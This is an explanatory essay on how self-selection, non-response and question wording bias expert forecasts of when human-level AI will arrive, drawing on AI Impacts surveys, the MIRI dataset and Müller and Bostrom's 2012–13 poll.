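# Self-selection and the accuracy of AI forecasts

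## How self-selection can bias a forecast

Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to join a group or answer a survey. Those who take part tend to differ from those who do not, and that difference alone can make an estimate based on their answers wrong. Statisticians call this error selection bias. It is a particular problem for forecasts about artificial intelligence. Nobody can yet check most predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, so readers rely on people who have thought hard about the subject, many of whom took it up because they already expected AI to matter a great deal.

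A poll from February 2026 illustrates the pattern. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The organisers cautioned that the respondents were self-selected. One reader commented that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry mainly about AI's present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The 2033 date may still be right, but it is hard to know how much weight to give the agreement of such a group.

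A timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach a given level. AGI broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but studies define it differently. The Summit's organisers asked about AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The main surveys of AI researchers ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had used the same term for a lower standard, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Such differences in wording can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the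 median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It is therefore worth checking that two groups answered the same question before attributing a difference in their forecasts to who was in each group.

### Knowledge and disposition

The usual argument for bias appears in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a page from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI timelines. A person's view of when AI will arrive depends on both their knowledge of AI and their disposition, a leaning towards early or late dates that comes from something other than that knowledge, such as general optimism or a particular reading of the history of technology. People with an early disposition are more likely to enter the field and, once in it, to work on AGI. Experts therefore give earlier dates than a random group of people would if they knew everything the experts know. AI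 Impacts limits the argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, as most in this field do.

Self-selection can bias a forecast even if no forecaster is dishonest or biased to begin with. As AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out, forecasters whose errors are pure noise will still produce an optimistic field if only the most optimistic of them enter it. The economist Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed more generally that someone who tries to pick the action most likely to succeed will more often pick one whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* supports this with experiments. In its four studies, students and managers failed to allow for the effect and ended up too optimistic about the options they had chosen. On this account, the inflated estimate comes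 before the choice and helps to cause it, unlike the familiar habit of talking up a decision afterwards. Neither Van den Steen's paper nor *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* deals with careers in AI, but the mechanism requires only a choice and some uncertainty.

Sorting people into groups by whether they expect AI early or late biases a forecast only when one group supplies more of the forecasts than its share of the people. If each group supplies its share, the average is the same as it was before the sorting. AI Impacts found that the surveys on its list were unbalanced in this way. 80% of them targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of that 80% targeted AGI researchers in particular.

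### A worked example

Suppose that everyone has the same knowledge, that dispositions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that only the tenth of people most disposed to expect AI early join the field. The cut-off is then 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, so every member leans at least 12.8 years early. The average member leans about 17.5 years early, or 1.755 standard deviations, which is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off (0.1755) divided by the share who join (0.1). Animal and plant breeders use the same calculation when they keep the best tenth of a population, and Walsh (2020) tabulates the multiplier (here 1.755) in *Short-Term Selection Response*, a set of lecture notes on genetics.

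Disposition is rarely the only reason to join. People also enter a field for the salary, or because they had a good teacher. Walsh gives the breeders' way of handling this, which carries over directly:

lean of the group = selection intensity × correlation × standard deviation

If the correlation between a person's disposition and whatever decides who joins is 0.5, members lean about 8.8 years early (1.755 × 0.5 × 10 years).

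| Share of people who join | Average lean if disposition alone decides | Average lean if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 years early | 4.0 years early |
| 20% | 14.0 years early | 7.0 years early |
| 10% | 17.5 years early | 8.8 years early |
| 5% | 20.6 years early | 10.3 years early |
| 1% | 26.7 years early | 13.3 years early |

These inputs are invented, because nobody has measured the spread of dispositions, but they show how the lean depends on group size and correlation. Shrinking the group from a tenth of people to a hundredth increases the lean by only about half, whereas halving the correlation halves it. A small group whose members joined for many different reasons may therefore lean less than a large one whose members joined only because they expect AGI soon. Selection also narrows the range of views within a group. When disposition alone determines who joins,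 the standard deviation among members is about 4 years instead of 10, and an outsider could easily mistake that agreement for confidence based on evidence.

With the same numbers, the bias in the average forecast depends on who supplies the forecasts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people join. The members lean 17.5 years early, and the other 900 lean about 2 years late because early-leaning people have left that group. The two leanings cancel when averaged over all 1,000 people, but if members supply 80% of the recorded forecasts, the average recorded forecast is nearly 14 years early.

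### What a gap between groups can mean

If members of a field predict AGI 17.5 years earlier than outsiders do, the whole difference might come from disposition, as in the example. It might equally arise because members have seen results that outsiders have not, in which case the outsiders are wrong. Either explanation, or any mixture of the two, would produce the same survey results. AI Impacts found that AGI researchers' forecasts were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, and conceded that it was hard to rule out expertise as the explanation.

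It also suggested that the bias is probably no larger than the gap. That seems to understate how large the bias could be, because the limit holds only if expertise doesn't push dates later, and knowing the obstacles well might do so. Suppose that expertise makes members' dates five years later and disposition makes them 22.5 years earlier. The gap is still 17.5 years, but the bias is 22.5.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes leaders of AI companies as obviously selected for optimism about AI and as having reasons to hype their own work. It also describes them as having the best view of the next generation of systems and as among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. The way such a group is selected is a reason to suspect that its forecasts are biased, but only comparing them with outcomes can show whether they are.

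### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome is known. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The table below compares two invented forecasters on the same four AI milestones, each with a deadline at the end of the year.

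| Milestone | Early-leaning forecaster | Late-leaning forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | Happened |
| B | 80% | 40% | Happened |
| C | 60% | 20% | Did not happen |
| D | 40% | 10% | Did not happen |

The squared errors add up to 0.57 for each forecaster, so both have a Brier score of 0.14. The score doesn't show that they erred in opposite directions, but the sums of their probabilities do. The early-leaning forecaster expected 2.7 milestones and the late-leaning one expected 1.3, while 2 happened. If milestone C had also happened, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.29, and the early-leaning forecaster would have looked far more accurate. AI milestones also tend to arrive together. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, a study of the forecasting site Metaculus, Dillon (2021) noted that faster progress could turn several open questions to "yes"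 at once. One fast year can therefore make everyone who leans early look more accurate than they are, and it is weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such questions among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

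Studies of AI often compare superforecasters, who are chosen for their past accuracy, with domain experts, who are chosen for their professional knowledge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts people as superforecasters if they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or if they later did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. The tournament and the site both dealt mostly with geopolitics. It is better to choose forecasters for accuracy than for enthusiasm, but superforecasters originally volunteered to answer geopolitical questions, and skill at those may not carry over to AI.

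### Four places where selection enters

Selection can affect who joins a group, who speaks or answers, which questions people ask, and which questions have resolved by the time forecasts are scored. Selection at any of these points can favour dates that are too early or too late.

The best-known effect of self-selection is that people who choose to work on AGI tend to expect it earlier than others do. Event hosts add to this bias through their choice of guests. One commenter on the Summit survey guessed that the guest list covered perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Sceptics also gather, and one of the groups that Müller and Bostrom polled had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where participants were often critical of large claims for easy progress. A general forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will soon transform the world has a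 good reason to go and work on it, and each one who leaves shifts the forecast of the remaining generalists a little later.

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. Müller and Bostrom heard from 65% of the people they approached from two AGI conferences in Oxford, which they had organised or hosted, but from only 10% of the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, most of whom probably did not know them. At least one sceptic refused to take part. As a result, AGI attendees were a fifth of the people asked but 42% of those who answered, and the median date for all respondents, 2040, was the same as the AGI attendees' own. Non-response bias may also have affected *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that might have experiences of their own. Specialists in AI research and policy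 guessed that the median answer in their own group would be a 32% chance of such systems arriving by a given year, but the actual median was 50%. *Futures with Digital Minds* allows that they may have misjudged their colleagues or that the keener colleagues may have been the ones who answered.

Public statements pass through a stronger filter than surveys do, because writing a book takes more conviction than filling in a form. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others will write about something else, so their views will go unrecorded. The same page describes a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An earlier version of a well-known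 dataset recorded the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. Here too, some selection works in the other direction. People like to state opinions they think others do not hold, so very late dates also get published, while unremarkable ones in the middle go unstated. From a rough comparison of statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimates that the net effect is to make published dates less than a decade earlier.

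The choice of questions matters even when everybody answers. If an interviewer asks whether AI will come within 70 years and records only the people who agree, the record will contain only "70-year" predictions, whatever the group believed. Asking about a nearer date would have produced nearer predictions. Forecasting sites need verifiable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the forecast target and so makes AGI look closer. But the main AGI question on Metaculus also requires robotic abilities, and 80,000 Hours thinks its criteria may therefore be met later than the arrival of AI that can do remote office work.

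Question writers also prefer some events to others. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends questions that resolve within a reasonable time and whose answers do not cluster near 0% or 100%. These rules are sensible for telling good forecasters from bad, but they exclude milestones that everyone regards as settled or remote. A group's record on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would forecast those milestones. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that users of Metaculus and of a similar site, PredictionBook, overestimated the chance that a question would resolve "yes". Many questions concern striking events, most of which do not happen, so a site full of them can make its users look too inclined to expect change.

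The last kind of selection comes from when questions resolve. Suppose 100 events each have a true 30% chance of happening within ten years, and a forecaster correctly says 30% for all of them. After two years, if the risk is steady, about seven have happened. None of the questions can have resolved "no", because the deadline is still eight years away. Scoring only the resolved questions at that point gives a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than saying 50% every time. Once all 100 have resolved, the score should be about 0.21.

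Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, named this effect and simulated it with 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The perfect forecasts looked too low at every date until the last deadline had passed. Real data from Metaculus showed the same effect on a small scale. Of 2,018 events, 35 had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, such as a question on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. Scoring only questions whose deadline has passed, whether or not the event came early, avoids this bias. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) excluded 35 Metaculus events for this reason.

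For AI the distortion can be much larger, because so many questions have distant deadlines. Dillon found that six of the seven Metaculus questions on AI dates that had resolved by 2021 had done so earlier than forecasters expected, which makes the forecasters look too cautious. He then checked all 41 date questions, including those still open. Forecasters had given five of them at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, but only two had, which is weak evidence in the other direction. This check also depends on up-to-date records. Comments on the site suggest that one of the other three should perhaps have resolved already, and delays in recording a "yes" make forecasters look too eager. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he meant to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but he had not done so eighteen months later.

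## AGI researchers and other AI researchers before 2015

In the early 2010s, most AI researchers worked on specific scientific and engineering problems. A small minority, who called their field AGI and held their own conferences, wanted to build general intelligence directly. Few people would join such a field without some hope that it could succeed. Two sources from these years show how the dates they predicted compare with those of other AI researchers: a collection of public predictions, and a survey in which four groups answered the same question.

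### The MIRI dataset

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 said when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first published analysis of these predictions. *AI timeline prediction data* explains how Armstrong reduced each statement to a single date. He took the year to which a person gave a 50% chance, or the midpoint if they gave a range. If they gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted. He had to use judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which can mean either a range or an end date.

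AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version from 2015. Its editors removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and some data that seemed to come from a biased search. They also added predictions they knew were missing, bringing the total to 65. For each statement, they recorded the earliest year by which it implied that AI was more likely than not. A prediction that AI would arrive in about 2045 was recorded as 2045, but a statement that it would obviously exist before the year 3000 was recorded as 3000, even if the person expected it much sooner. The editors then sorted people into four groups by their apparent research and activities, and acknowledged that the categories were ambiguous. The results for statements made since 2000 were as follows.

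| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median AGI researcher's forecast was 18 years earlier than that of the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI Impacts found a gap of only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least 60 years between the least optimistic. Self-selection would produce this pattern, because someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to work on AGI, while many people who expect it soon still work on ordinary AI problems.

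These medians are imprecise. With 13 statements, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the third-earliest date to the third-latest. The statements were also made over a span of at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether AGI researchers made their statements earlier. Armstrong's later calculation avoids that problem by counting years from when each statement was made. It found that 54% of AGI researchers' statements put AI 10 to 25 years away, against 27% of other AI researchers' statements.

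Most of the recent statements also seem to come from one source. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 27 predictions in the dataset from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, including 10 by AGI researchers and 13 by other AI researchers. *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces the email in which Kruel asked academics for their views on possible risks from AI and said he would publish the answers on LessWrong, a community blog. The 18-year gap thus depends heavily on who chose to reply to him. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser estimated that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees.

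One advantage of Kruel's interviews over the rest of the dataset is that he asked everyone nearly the same question at about the same time. The question was when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The median answer was 2031 among his AGI researchers and 2062 among his other AI researchers, a gap of 31 years. Differences in wording or timing are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups in the full dataset.

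Armstrong and Sotala's original analysis had missed this difference. They reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, which would have suggested that neither knowledge of AI nor the choice to work on it affected the dates people predicted. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, but Armstrong and Sotala had taken it to record whether the person was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but maintained that there were still good reasons to distrust experts' predictions, including how widely they disagreed and how many past predictions had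 failed.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom asked all their respondents, between November 2012 and May 2013, when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, which they defined by most human professions and not by every task. They recruited from four groups:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended the 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists.
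- **AGI:** people who attended the two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

| Group | Asked | Answered | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
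|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

TOP100 is the most useful comparison for the AGI group because its members qualified by citations rather than by attending an event. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, judged it the only survey up to then whose participants were mainly AI scientists, were not mainly AGI enthusiasts and met an objective standard. The AGI group's 50% date was ten years earlier than TOP100's, a smaller gap than in the MIRI dataset. The mean dates were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072. The form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could move a mean by decades, and even the AGI group must have given some.

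The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen after machines reached the human level. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point, while the median TOP100 author gave 50%. The belief that human-level AI would quickly lead to something much more powerful may have drawn people to AGI conferences more than the belief that human-level AI was close.

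The published dates also leave out everyone who answered "never". Only seven respondents did so for the 50% date, but 28 of the 170 did for the 90% date. Counting those 28 as later than any year would move the overall 90% median past the reported 2075, to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less willing to respond. They had avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", and in their letter they encouraged people who thought the exercise misguided to take part. But they also said they would use the answers in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI since the 1970s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused. "I wouldn't think of responding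 to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. One refusal hardly changes a median, but it shows that people who reject a questionnaire's premise may decline to answer it.

To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100 and urged them by personal email to respond. One person from PT-AI and two from TOP100 replied. The PT-AI member's date for a 50% chance of HLMI was decades later than that group's median, while the two TOP100 authors' dates averaged about 2025, roughly 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom cautiously concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

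Three answers are too few to settle the question. If two thirds of the TOP100 authors who did not respond expected HLMI later than the group's median, two of them picked at random would still both give earlier dates one time in nine. The two who replied were also not a random pick, since the other 15 ignored even a personal request, and people with something striking to say may be easier to persuade. If the 71 authors who did not answer the original survey do tend to expect HLMI later than those who did, the true gap between TOP100 and the AGI group is larger than ten years.

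### Does the gap limit the bias?

AI Impacts argues that selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' predicted dates. Selection, expertise, wishful thinking and underestimating how long one's own projects take could all make AGI researchers' dates earlier, and there are few obvious reasons to expect effects in the other direction. If all the causes make the dates earlier, the effect of selection can be no larger than the gap.

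If selection is the only cause, it is possible to work out how much of the gap belongs to each group. The rest of the field then leans slightly late, as in the earlier worked example, so the AGI researchers' own bias is a little smaller than the gap:

bias of the AGI group = gap × (1 − the AGI group's share of the field)

If a tenth of AI researchers worked on AGI, an 18-year gap between their average forecast and everyone else's would mean that AGI researchers' forecasts were 16.2 years earlier than the average for all AI researchers, and everyone else's were 1.8 years later.

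The limit fails if expertise makes people's dates later. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports one hint that it might. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Around half of the answers were between 5% and 10%, which at a steady pace implies a total of at least 200 years to reach human level. A 2016 survey with similar questions did not appear to find such long waits, so Hanson's result may reflect his small sample.

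The 18-year figure also doesn't measure any bias that AGI researchers share with other AI researchers. Those other researchers chose their field too, and their median was 50 years earlier than that of people outside AI. The limit for AGI researchers would be 68 years if they were compared with those outsiders, although the outsiders' median comes from only six statements. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is also uncertain. It was 10 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 18 in the MIRI dataset and 31 among Kruel's interviewees.

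### The forecasts in late 2026

All of the groups' 10% dates have passed. They ranged from 2020 to 2024 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the median for Kruel's interviewees was 2025. No AI can yet do most human professions, many of which require physical work, but this doesn't count against the forecasters, who gave AI only a 10% chance of doing so by those dates. In October 2015 Muehlhauser, who had helped to commission the MIRI dataset, confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. He was right, including by his own suggested standard of matching the median worker in 95% of occupations.

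The 50% dates are still in the future, but the AGI researchers' dates of 2031 and 2033 look much less bold than they did in 2012. AI already performs at a professional level in much of mathematics and programming, two of the four areas in Kruel's question. If AI reaches human level in the early 2030s, the AGI researchers will have been more accurate than the other AI researchers.

That would not prove that AGI researchers knew more than the others. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% chose artificial neural networks and 36% chose large datasets. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on very large datasets, but AGI researchers were not significantly more likely than the others to pick either. The one clear difference was that 46% of AGI researchers, and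 none of the TOP100 authors, chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which has contributed little to recent progress. AGI researchers may still have had good grounds for their dates, since it is possible to estimate when AI will arrive from trends in computing power without knowing how to build it.

An earlier generation of enthusiasts did much worse. The MIRI dataset contains seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000, and their median date was 1988. Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Only 27% of them expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The pioneers who published dates were decades too early, while most of the poll respondents correctly expected a longer wait. Human-level AI can arrive only once, so if it arrived in the 2030s, everyone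 whose 2012 forecast was relatively early would look accurate, whatever their reasons.

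## Surveys of authors at the main AI conferences

Surveying everyone who publishes AI research, whatever they think about AGI, can avoid the bias of an AGI conference. AI Impacts has done this four times with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invites every author it can reach who recently published at a leading venue. The organisers don't have to judge who counts as an expert, and enthusiasts can't volunteer. But authors still decide whether to reply, and all of them chose to work on AI, which probably favours people who find the technology promising.

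*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds and compares them with the first.

| Round | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

To get these dates, they asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. Each date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, released in September 2026, covers the December 2024 round and describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

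### Who answered

In 2023 the organisers wrote individually to about 20,000 authors from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains how they tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50 each to give people without strong views on the subject a reason to answer.

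About 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts considers that typical or better for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few can have quit over the questions about human extinction.

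The organisers also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. The second difference matters for timelines because in 2016, 2022 and 2023 people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, whereas critics of the survey usually suspect it would have given a later one.

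### Did unconcerned researchers stay away?

Most criticism of the survey concerns its results on risk. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI and may never have opened the survey. The reader pointed out that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and suggested offering $100 to a smaller random sample. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the invitation had not been specific about the topic, and that her attempt at paying $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

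Another commenter estimated how much self-selection could have skewed the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the true figure would be about 20%. The commenter found a threefold difference implausible, since the largest differences in response rate between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5-fold. A 1.5-fold difference would put the true figure at about 30% or 50%, depending on which group was more likely to answer.

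AI Impacts' best evidence against self-selection bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI, yet their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is a good reply to the claim that worried people produced the headline risk figure. It is less useful for forecasts of dates, because a researcher who has never thought about superintelligence may still have firm views on how fast the field is moving. It also doesn't rule out refusals like the one Müller and Bostrom received from Dreyfus. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents.

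*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the raw answers from the 2023 round, which we can use to extend the commenter's arithmetic to dates. Among respondents who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 20 years and the 85th percentile was 50. The table below shows roughly what the median would have been for everyone invited, under different assumptions about who replied. It assumes that answers between 20 and 50 years were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

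| Assumption | Median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|
| Respondents are typical of everyone invited | 20 years |
| A tenth of non-respondents refused because they expect HLMI very late | 23 years |
| People who expect HLMI within 20 years were 1.5 times as likely to reply | 25 years |
| People who expect HLMI within 20 years were 3 times as likely to reply | 31 years |

If researchers who expect early dates were less likely to respond, correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. In either direction, a difference in response rates as large as those between demographic groups would move the date by only about five years.

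### The effect of wording

Changes in wording moved the forecast date much further. The organisers randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question, so the groups differed only by chance, and any large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

The HLMI question was about tasks, whereas full automation of labour requires that, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. Since occupations consist of tasks, a world with HLMI should already have full automation or be close to it. Yet in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare, respondents put full automation more than sixty years later than HLMI.

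The researchers could not explain the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the full automation question, people gave dates for automating four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made them more cautious, because it is easier to imagine an obstacle to automating a surgeon's work than to automating "every task".

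The second variation was in the form of the answer. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone arriving. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. A consistent group would give matching answers to both. Adamczewski's figures for 2023 show how far the respondents' answers were from matching.

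| Milestone | Median wait for a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | Median chance within 20 years (fixed years) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% |
| Full automation of labour | 70 years | 2% |

One half of the sample gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the other half gave it a 30% chance. In Grace and colleagues' averaged curves, the chance reached 50% after 17 years in one framing and 34 in the other. The published date of 2047 combines the two framings.

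In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues directly compared the effects of question wording and respondents' backgrounds. They surveyed authors from two of the same conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in late 2019. When they analyzed backgrounds alone, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America. When they added survey features, the framing was the only significant predictor, and the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter. Where a researcher comes from may still matter, but the effect of framing was easier to detect.

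Another check supports the HLMI date over the full automation date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI, and much shorter than the 93 they gave for full automation or the two centuries implied by Hanson's informal poll.

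Adamczewski found that the HLMI result had been reported far more widely than the one for full automation, so selection re-entered after the survey, when people chose which answer to repeat. He recommends combining the two questions, which in his version gives a median of 2073, but he would prefer people not to quote a single year. By his estimate, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that full automation, of tasks or occupations, would be feasible by 2048. A small group selected for expecting early dates would be expected to agree far more closely.

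### Changes between rounds

The HLMI date in the 2016 round was about two decades later than the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although the 2016 definition was also more demanding. By the 2022 round, the date had changed by only one year. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

The shift more likely came from researchers changing their minds after seeing ChatGPT, which came out between the two rounds, than from a change in who answered. The organisers had expanded from two venues to six, but authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. A change in framing did not cause the shift, because even the framing that produced later forecasts gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than both framings combined had given in 2022 (37 years).

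Different people answered in each round, so the comparison can't show how any individual's view changed. Zhang and colleagues came closer to that by writing again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies, of which they could match 49 to the person's earlier answers. Between 2016 and 2019 this group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date for the wider samples barely changed, going from 2058 to 2060. (Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 figure with a different method of averaging, and gave their new respondents a slightly weaker definition of human-level AI.)

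The 14-year change was not statistically significant in a group of 49. This is a reason for caution about the gaps of 10 to 31 years between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, most of which come from groups of that size or smaller. The 49 had also selected themselves twice, by answering the first survey and then the second. Of the people who replied the second time, 14% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This difference can't by itself explain the change, since the same people answered both times, but researchers educated in Asia might have changed their minds differently.

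Forecasts of HLMI also seem to have little connection with forecasts of particular tasks. Between 2016 and 2019 the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the HLMI date hardly moved. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents apparently don't estimate the HLMI date by considering each task that AI can't yet do.

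### Forecasts of particular milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but some of the forecasts about specific tasks can be checked. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and could fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents can already do both, so these forecasts were reasonable, if a little cautious.

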